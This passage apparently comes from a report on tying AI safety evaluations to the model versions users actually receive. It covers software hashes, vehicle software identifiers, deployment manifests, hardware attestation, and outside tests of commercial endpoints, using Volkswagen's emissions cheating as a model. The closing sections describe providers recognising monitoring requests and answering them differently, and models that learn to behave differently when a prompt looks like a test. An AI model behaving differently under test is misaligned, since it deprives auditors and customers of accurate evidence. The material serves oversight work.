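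A part number identifies a design, not an individual copy. Ford rightly kept the part numbers for its replacement suspension knuckles, so a mechanic needs some other mark, such as a production date, to tell a sound knuckle from a suspect one. The person who assigns a part number can also fail to change it when the design changes. A file's hash does not depend on anyone's decision. If GM's switch had been software, a changed version would have had a different hash even if the engineer had kept the old name.

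### Software numbers for cars

Manufacturers can now change a car's software after the sale, which makes GM's problem more common. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) sets requirements for software updates, including one concerning the RX Software Identification Number, or RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of the regulation under which an authority approved a system. For example, Regulation No. 79 covers steering, so the software that affects a car's steering approval has an R79SWIN.

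The manufacturer defines each software identification number (RXSWIN) and keeps a register that an authority can audit. For each RXSWIN, the register describes all the relevant software before and after an update, including its versions and integrity-checking data such as hashes. The manufacturer also needs a way to verify that the software in a component matches the register.

A carmaker that changes its steering software must first assess whether the change affects the approval and whether the old test results still cover the car. If the change leads to an extended or new approval, the carmaker must also change the R79SWIN. An inspector can then plug a reader into the car's diagnostic socket, read the number and compare it with the approval. If the car does not store these numbers, the manufacturer must declare the car's software versions to the authority and make them readable through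 the same socket.

The number doesn't change with every edit. Two cars with the same R79SWIN can run different steering software if the difference did not need a new or extended approval. This suits inspectors, who care whether the approval covers the car, but it relies on the manufacturer to classify changes correctly. An engineer who wrongly called a change minor would leave the number unchanged, much as GM's engineer did. The register should still reveal the change to anyone who checks it, because the new software has a new hash.

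The regulation's definition of a software update includes changes to configuration parameters. An equivalent rule for AI would cover changes to system prompts and effort settings as well as weights.

The original text applies these rules where a vehicle type "uses RXSWIN", so a manufacturer can avoid the number by declaring its versions instead. Regulators have been working on a stricter revision. Under one working paper's interpretation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, the revised text requires a number for every approval that a manufacturer assesses when it updates registered vehicles, unless it plans no updates for that system. A May 2026 proposal would add software identification to 13 regulations, including those on brakes and steering (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It would also let a manufacturer get different approvals for the software in new cars and in cars already on the road.

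Five years after the first rules took effect, regulators were therefore still working out how one number should relate to many approvals. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, had already argued that governments needed to harmonise their registration laws so that manufacturers could update registered cars in ways that affect their approval.

### Checking the installed program

An inspector who reads a car's software identification number (RXSWIN) learns which software the car is supposed to have, but certification schemes for voting and gambling machines let officials check the program itself. A laboratory tests the program, and the certifying body keeps the approved version and its hash. An official can later compute the hash of the program installed in a polling station or casino and compare the two. If they match, the installed program is the approved one, bit for bit.

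The hash comparison should cover only the files that are meant to stay the same. A voting machine needs a new list of candidates for each election, so a hash of everything on its disk would never match the certified value. The official has to check the fixed program and the election data separately. Many AI products have the same problem because a provider may insert the date or the user's name into the system prompt. A hash of the finished prompt would then differ between conversations, but a hash of the template would not.

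If the machine's own program computes the hash, a tampered program can display the approved value. The official therefore needs to read the storage with separate equipment or rely on a part of the machine that the program can't alter. A customer using an AI model on someone else's servers can't read the storage and usually has no access to such a part.

A matching hash means that the laboratory's findings apply to this machine, but the approved program could still miscount votes if the laboratory missed an error.

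### What AI providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders can connect an AI model's published safety tests with the model people use. Their study covers seven companies that host models and nine that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21.

The scorecard for the nine providers has 29 questions about topics such as version names, change logs, the withdrawal of old models and safety reports. One person scored the providers using public documents and standard access to the services, and recorded a source and a quoted passage for each score. Where documents had changed, the rater used archived copies from up to a year earlier. The study's other author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores. Every question on which all nine scored zero was also checked for a counterexample.

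Providers scored an average of 16.4 out of 37 points, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23.

| What an outsider can find | Providers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results with figures | 7 |
| A documented identifier that will not change its meaning | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
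| A way to match a served response to the evaluation of that version | 0 |

Most of the nine providers run serious tests and publish the results. The gap is in connecting those results to a version. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 names the tested models as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Customers of OpenAI's programming interface can request a dated snapshot such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't identify which snapshot produced its results. None of the seven providers that also run a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

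Anthropic came closest. Its identifiers have referred to fixed snapshots since the Claude 4.6 models, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. Its score is partial because some of the card's dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, so they may not describe the released model.

The last two rows of the table require different remedies. A provider could easily fix the first of these by printing the exact identifier next to each result. But an outsider would still have to trust that the provider's servers run that snapshot, because the identifier in a response is a label the provider attaches, like the part number on GM's switch.

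The host Replicate gives each deployment a hash, an identifier computed from its content. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served version is identical. That seems too strong for an ordinary customer, who still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names. But the scheme does prevent the mistake at GM, because any change to the content also changes the identifier as long as Replicate follows its rule for computing it. Testers can also still request an old version by its hash, which is harder when a provider retires its snapshots.

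Withdrawal dates can differ between sellers too. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own interface on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service planned to offer it until 10 September. A customer who heard that the model had been retired could still have been using a product built on it.

The scorecard measures only what providers disclose, so a company with excellent internal records could score badly. Meta's service was also partly closed to outsiders during the study. The researchers have not measured how often independent raters would agree, so a difference of a point or two between companies means little. The zero in the last row is more reliable, because the researchers looked for exceptions and a single one would have overturned it.

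### A manifest for a deployed system

A provider could identify a whole deployment by publishing a manifest, a list of everything that affects how the model behaves. Most of the entries come from Abraham and Bucknall's list of parts that providers change. The example below is invented, but the last column uses cases from earlier sections.

| Part | Example entry | A change it would record |
|---|---|---|
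| Weights | SHA-256 hash of the weight files | Further post-training, as with o1 |
| Number format | 16-bit weights, 8-bit cache | A coarser cache, as in the Gemma test |
| Serving software | Version of the sampling code and compiler | The sampling code behind Claude's top-k fault |
| Hardware | Type of chip | OpenAI's removal of older machines |
| System prompt | Hash of the template | The lines added to Grok's prompt |
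| Filters | Version of each classifier | A host's default content filter |
| Tools and harness | Names, versions and permissions | Claude Code's reasoning bug |
| Reasoning effort | High | Claude Code's change to medium |
| Routing | Version of the rule | A new rule for choosing between models |

The provider can then compute a hash of the manifest and use it as a single identifier for the deployment. If any entry changes, so does the identifier. A test report would include this identifier with its results, and the service would return the current deployment's identifier with each answer.

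When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort in March 2026, for instance, the identifier would have changed while the weights entry stayed the same. A business customer comparing the two manifests could see that only the effort had changed. It might then rerun its coding tests, keep its refusal results for the time being, and not retest the products in which it sets the effort itself. With only a single version number, it could not tell which results to reuse.

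The identifier in each answer has to describe what actually ran, so each server should compute its own. If servers had done this when Anthropic misrouted some Sonnet 4 requests in August 2025, the affected answers would have carried a different identifier, and the mistake could have been visible within hours. An identifier copied from the official settings would have looked normal.

Identifiers would also help with complaints. Suppose users report 10 problems per 10,000 sessions with the usual deployment and 40 per 10,000 with a faulty one that serves a tenth of sessions. The overall rate rises only from 10 to 13, which looks like ordinary variation. Sorting the complaints by identifier would show the fourfold difference. GM's investigators lacked this kind of information, so they could sort crashes by model year but not by switch.

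A manifest can't record some influences, such as changes to the web pages that a search tool finds. A provider that runs many experiments at once would also have dozens of valid identifiers on the same day, too many for customers to test.

### Getting the chip to vouch for the software

A manifest is still the provider's own statement, and asking the model what it is doesn't help verify that statement. Cai and colleagues put questions such as "Who are you?" to several models and their 8-bit copies, 500 times each. At best, the models gave their family name and developer. They correctly answered direct questions about their size and number format less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling a model that it was Llama, made by Meta, usually changed its answer.

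Hardware attestation obtains a signed statement from the chip instead. Designs differ, but the process works roughly like this:

1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each chip and vouches for the public key that matches it.
2. When the server starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads into a protected area, which other programs on the machine can't read or change. That software then computes hashes of the weights and settings.
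3. The customer's computer sends a random number. The chip signs a message containing that number and the hashes. Because the number is new each time, the provider can't reuse an old message.
4. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the hashes with those in the test report.
5. The signed message also includes an encryption key that exists only inside the protected area. The customer encrypts requests with it, so a different server can't read or answer them.

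With this procedure, an outside laboratory could test the model on an attested server and record the hashes without receiving the weights. If a customer's server later reports the same hashes, the customer has the version that the laboratory tested. None of the nine providers offers this connection between the tested version and the one customers use.

The customer has to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. Researchers have broken the protections of several such chips, often by using physical access to the machine, which a dishonest provider has. Cai and colleagues consider the method promising but dependent on specific infrastructure. They also describe a mathematical alternative, zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computation was correct without revealing the inputs or weights. These proofs don't require trust in special hardware, but they currently need far too much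 extra computing to be practical for large models.

A signed statement covers only the parts that the protected software records. A request to a commercial chatbot may also pass through a router, a filter and a search tool on other machines. If the provider attests only the model servers, it can change the filter without altering the statement. The customer's software also has to check the statement on every connection, because a provider could otherwise attest one server and send most requests to another.

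Attestation also confirms which version is running but not that it works correctly. An attested copy can still give wrong answers, and only tests of those answers would find the problem. A chip affected by the compiler bug behind Claude's top-k fault would have produced a valid signature, because it would have been running exactly the software it reported. A processor that miscalculates, like the one Bronson's colleagues found, can also report the right hashes.

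### What can be published

Identification is easier for AI models than for factory-made products because weights copy exactly. A single identifier covers both the design and the copy, so providers don't need to record which batch a set of weights came from.

A hash doesn't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. The manifest narrows down where the difference is, but someone still has to judge whether it matters, using change control or a bridging study. An RXSWIN is less precise but reflects that judgement, because it changes only when the approval does. AI providers could use both a hash that changes with every build and an approval number that changes only when a reviewer decides that the old tests no longer apply. Outsiders could then see the effect of each reviewer's decisions by counting how many different builds had shared one approval number.

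Secrecy limits how much of a manifest a provider can publish. A full description of its filters would help people get around them, and its serving software may give it a cost advantage over competitors. The provider can safely publish the hash of a large weight file, because the hash reveals nothing useful about the weights. Hashes of short entries are less safe to publish. For example, anyone who saw the hash of an effort setting could hash "low", "medium" and "high" and see which one matched. To prevent this, the provider can add a long random string to each entry before hashing it, and give the string to any auditor who needs to check the entry.

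If an AI company published the hash of its tested weights on the day it finished testing, it could not later claim to have tested a different file. A regulator who gained access to the company's servers months later could hash the weights there and compare the two hashes. For a closed model, this check requires either an inspection or attestation.

The vehicle rules divide information in a similar way. Anyone with a suitable reader can get the RXSWIN from the car, while the register and the manufacturer's confidential details go to the authorities. An AI provider could return an identifier with every answer, publish a dated notice of which parts had changed, and show the full manifest only to an auditor. A pharmacy chain would then learn on the same day that its supplier had replaced a filter, but not what the new filter blocks, so it would have to retest its assistant or rely on the auditor's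 judgement.

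## Field sampling: testing what users actually receive

A manifest records what a provider believes it is running. Field sampling tests the product as buyers get it, so it can find faults the maker has hidden or does not know about. The best-known example is the testing of Volkswagen's diesel cars.

### The Volkswagen diesels

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel vehicles on American roads. The team rented two of the vehicles and got the third from a private owner. They confirmed that none showed a fault code, fitted portable instruments and drove each vehicle on five routes around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*).

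One car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. When a laboratory in California ran both cars through the official test, in which a car drives on rollers, they emitted about half the limit and a little over a third of it, respectively. The report does not name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both cars as Volkswagens.

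High emissions on the road did not prove that anyone had cheated, because European researchers had already found that diesel cars exceeded their limits on the road by an average factor of 4 to 7. But ordinary driving was a poor explanation for the high emissions in these tests. The third vehicle tested stayed at or below the limit except on a mountain route, where it emitted about 10 times the limit. One of the Los Angeles routes closely followed the streets that engineers had used to develop the official test. The team also started each drive with a warm engine, which usually emits less than a cold one.

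Regulators got the explanation in 2015, when Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In normal driving, it made the emission controls less effective.

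According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), about 590,000 vehicles were affected, with emissions up to 40 times the limit. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* also states that the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. The university's award for the project was about $69,387, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

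Checks on production cars could not have revealed this design. Every car left the factory with the software its maker intended, so an inspector who compared it with the approved type would have found a match. If the official test had been repeated, the car would have passed again. The US also had a programme for testing cars already in use, but it ran them on rollers in a laboratory, not under real driving conditions.

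The university had an advantage because it tested on the road, which did not trigger the special settings. It needed only a few cars because the fault was in the design. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that its checks would include screening for software of this kind. European officials had already been considering randomly generated laboratory tests and road tests with portable instruments, both of which make it harder for a car's software to detect a test.

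### What to sample in an AI service

Copies of an AI model's weights are identical, so a tester has to sample requests instead of copies. The requests should cover different servers, hosts, times and settings, since any of these can change the answers.

These differences can combine. A tester who wants to cover four hosts, three times of day and three levels of reasoning effort has 36 combinations to test, and a fault might appear in only one of them. At 20 requests per combination, the tester needs 720 requests. A large sample from one host at one time of day would be easier to collect but could miss the fault.

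Outsiders can use three methods for this sampling. Researchers have applied each to commercial endpoints, the addresses where hosts offer particular models.

### Comparing answers with the published weights

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a service's answers with those of a reference model that the tester runs. This works well for open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, because anyone can download the weights.

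The tester sends the same prompts to both and collects several answers to each, with the software choosing tokens at random as it would in ordinary use. Two correct copies will therefore give different answers, so the tester has to compare the overall patterns. Gao and colleagues measure how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token. They then calculate

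distance = similarity within the reference + similarity within the service − 2 × similarity between the two

Suppose two reference answers match at 40% of positions on average, two answers from the service match at 44%, and a reference answer matches a service answer at 35%. The distance is 0.40 + 0.44 − 2 × 0.35, or 0.14. If both sets came from the same model, the distance would be close to zero. To check whether 0.14 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and recalculate the distance each time. If few of the shuffles give a distance of 0.14 or more, the service probably differs from the reference.

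In simulations with about 10 answers per prompt, the method detected changes such as rounding the weights or adding a hidden watermark to the text with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Llama model on computer code and tested it on passages from Wikipedia. The method detected the change more than half the time, even after a single pass through the training data. This is direct evidence that fine-tuning on one subject can affect a model's answers on another, which makes it harder for a developer to argue that a change affects only the subject it was meant for.

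In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that served four Llama models. They counted an endpoint as different only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights, and 11 did. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 0.3 false alarms among 31 endpoints. Each test cost less than a dollar.

Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as that model differed from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only two of the nine companies disclosed techniques that could change a model's answers. One of them, Together AI, passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. According to the paper, no provider saw the results before publication. The code is public, so others can repeat the tests, although the 2024 results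 may no longer describe these services.

### Following the probabilities

Some services return each answer with the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) that the model gave to the most likely next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these to watch for changes to the model. They send only the letter "x" as the prompt and request one token in reply. Most changes to a model affect all its answers slightly, so even this prompt can reveal them.

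Log-probabilities vary between identical requests, partly because of the batching effect described earlier. The tester therefore averages each token's log-probability over several requests and compares the averages from two periods. Suppose one token's average moves from −0.30 to −0.42 and another's from −1.80 to −1.60. The average absolute change is (0.12 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.16. The tester can use shuffling again to decide whether this change is due to chance.

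Chauvin and colleagues compared their method, log-probability tracking, with Model Equality Testing on five small models, each altered in 58 ways, some as small as a single step of fine-tuning. Log-probability tracking gave a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Model Equality Testing. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking and $146 with Model Equality Testing. Chauvin and colleagues also designed the benchmark, and they filled it with the small changes that their method detects well.

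Researchers checked 189 live endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. They counted a change only if the average log-probability moved by at least 1.0, meaning the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7 or more. The count probably leaves out many smaller changes. On the other hand, two of the changes appeared in both the paid and free versions of the same service, so they may have been counted twice.

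Models with open weights accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes. The 33 endpoints from OpenAI and xAI had one suspected change between them in nearly ten endpoint-years of monitoring, while the other providers averaged about one per endpoint per year. The host of an open-weight model chooses how to run it and can replace it, so public weights don't guarantee that customers get a stable model.

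No provider confirmed any of these changes. The researchers contacted four of them about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

Only 23% of responding endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI services, returned log-probabilities. In 2026 Chauvin and colleagues proposed a method for the rest, B3IT, which needs only the text of the answers. It uses border inputs, prompts for which two next tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the most probable.

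A simple formula shows why these prompts are useful. The model gives each token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. If only tokens A and B are in contention, and A's score is higher than B's by a gap *g*, the chance of choosing A at temperature *t* is

1 / (1 + e^(−*g*/*t*))

At first the tokens are tied, so *g* is 0 and each appears half the time. A small update then raises A's score by 0.01. At temperature 1, A's chance rises only to 50.25%, and a tester would need a huge sample to notice. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so B almost disappears from the answers. If A had started with a lead of 5 points, it would have been chosen every time at the low temperature both before and after the update, and the tester would have seen no change.

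Exact ties should be rare, but limited numerical precision and the batching effect make them common enough in practice. To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then sends each of these prompts 50 times to record its usual mix of answers, and three times at each later check.

One prompt with two evenly tied tokens is not enough, because three answers will all be the same 25% of the time even when nothing has changed. With five prompts, the chance of this happening on all of them is about 0.1%, if the prompts are independent. On a benchmark of altered models, B3IT with five prompts performed almost as well as log-probability tracking. Hourly checks with B3IT cost about $2.20 a year, compared with $67 for the closest competing method that used only the text.

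Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints for border inputs and found at least one on 73% to 78% of them, depending on how thoroughly they searched. They monitored only 53 endpoints, from an earlier set, for changes, checking them daily for 23 days, and detected lasting changes on eight.

One of the eight changes matched an entry in Together AI's public change log. On 29 January 2026, the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different, larger model. As with GM's ignition switch, the old name stayed in use, but Together AI had published the change. Two other changes, to a DeepSeek model at other hosts, may have been similar replacements. The remaining five have no public explanation.

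| Method | What the tester needs | Cost of hourly checks for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices | Result on live services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers from the service and from a reference | $146 | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from the published weights |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities from the service | $0.14 | 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints in over four months |
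| B3IT | The first word of each answer at temperature 0 | $2.20 | Changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days |

### How many requests it takes to hit a fault

These methods are best at detecting changes that affect every request. Anthropic's misrouting fault in 2025 affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The calculation for acceptance sampling also applies here, with requests in place of units. To have a 95% chance of hitting at least one misrouted request, a tester needs

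*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

independent requests, where *p* is the share affected.

| Share of requests misrouted | Requests needed to hit one | Requests needed if only 1 in 10 bad answers is recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% (the peak on Amazon's service) | 1,663 | 16,642 |
| 0.8% | 373 | 3,744 |
| 16% | 18 | 186 |

A tester can hit a misrouted request without noticing, because the answer can look normal. The last column is based on the invented assumptions that the tester recognises one bad answer in ten and never mistakes a good answer for a bad one. The second assumption is optimistic. Some faults are easy to recognise. For instance, a program can search English answers for Thai characters, and a single match would justify an investigation. But if the only symptom is a slightly lower success rate, the tester has to compare averages, which takes far more requests when so few are affected.

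A tester who sends one request an hour needs more than 15 days to send 373. The misrouted share stayed near 0.8% from 5 to 29 August, so at least one hourly request would very probably have been misrouted in that time. Log-probability tracking would still have been unlikely to detect the fault, because it compares averages over 24 requests and most groups of 24 would have contained no misrouted request. A tester could look for single unusual readings instead, but this would work only if the wrong servers returned clearly different probabilities.

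Requests also have to be independent. Anthropic's system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server, so a long conversation gives the tester little more than one chance to hit the fault. If a tester sends 373 messages in ten long sessions, and every message in a session goes to the same type of server, the chance of hitting the fault at a fault rate of 0.8% is about 8%, instead of the 95% that independent requests would give. The tester needs 373 separate sessions, preferably from several accounts and locations in case the provider also routes requests by customer or region.

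### What a detected change means

Outsiders have no reference weights for closed models such as GPT or Claude. They can compare a service's current answers with its past ones, which shows whether the service has changed since they started watching, but not whether it originally matched the tested version. If someone had monitored o1 from the day of its release, they might have seen no change, even though OpenAI had run some of its safety tests on an earlier checkpoint.

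An outside laboratory that tests a closed model before release could save the model's answers to a private set of prompts, then send the same prompts to the public service after launch, using the same settings. A close match would link the safety results to the model customers use, without giving anyone the weights. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because the comparison methods can detect changes far too small to matter.

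Answers can also change without getting worse. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Two services can give very different answers and still have similar accuracy if nearly all the answers are wrong. One of the 37 changes that log-probability tracking detected was probably superficial, since the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to the tokens changed.

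Log-probability tracking can also miss real changes. For example, a provider could make answers shorter without affecting the first token. A tester who sent a one-letter prompt through Anthropic's API would have missed all three Claude Code faults in 2026, because they affected only Anthropic's own products. To find faults like these, a tester has to send requests through the product itself.

Chauvin and colleagues say that providers should disclose any systematic change, because it could affect research or software that relies on the service. This is reasonable for disclosure but would be a poor rule for retesting, since many changes are harmless. Their suggestion to use cheap monitoring to trigger a more thorough investigation is more practical. An alarm would then lead to a bridging study on the tasks that matter to the customer.

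Testers may also need the provider's permission. The university could rent a Volkswagen and drive it wherever it liked, but an AI service runs on the provider's computers. The provider's terms may forbid benchmarking, a restriction covered in Abraham and Bucknall's survey of providers, and the provider can close a tester's account. A regulator could require access, but if it used a special account, the provider would know which requests were tests.

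### When the test is recognisable

An AI provider could recognise tests and treat them differently, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests. An hourly request containing only the letter "x" and asking for one token is much easier to recognise than a car on rollers. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could identify such requests and answer them consistently while changing the model for everyone else. They think this could create detectable inconsistencies elsewhere. They also think getting caught would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would, but Volkswagen cheated despite similar risks.

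Providers can also make monitoring harder without trying to deceive anyone. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, but not on its own interface. The researchers do not report a reason. The change made one-token checks impossible through OpenRouter and longer checks more expensive.

The cheapest tests are the easiest for a provider to recognise. Model Equality Testing costs more, but it works with any prompts, including real customer questions. A tester could also send the same prompts through a known auditor's account and several ordinary accounts, and use Model Equality Testing to compare the answers. If the provider served the auditor a full-precision model and everyone else a 4-bit copy, the answers would probably differ. This is like testing the same car in the laboratory and on the road, except that the tester can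 keep everything but the account the same.

However, this comparison can't detect a model that behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, which a model could learn in training without anyone intending it. Both accounts would send test-like prompts and get the same careful answers. A tester comparing the service with the original weights would also get careful answers from both. Comparing two Volkswagens on rollers would have failed for the same reason.

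Testing for this problem requires evidence from real use. A business customer has an advantage because it already has records of what the model did for its staff. The pharmacy chain could have pharmacists check a random sample of the orders its assistant had placed. If 300 orders contained no mistakes, the true error rate would probably be below 1%. The requests would contain no sign of a test, because the orders would be chosen for checking only after the assistant had acted.
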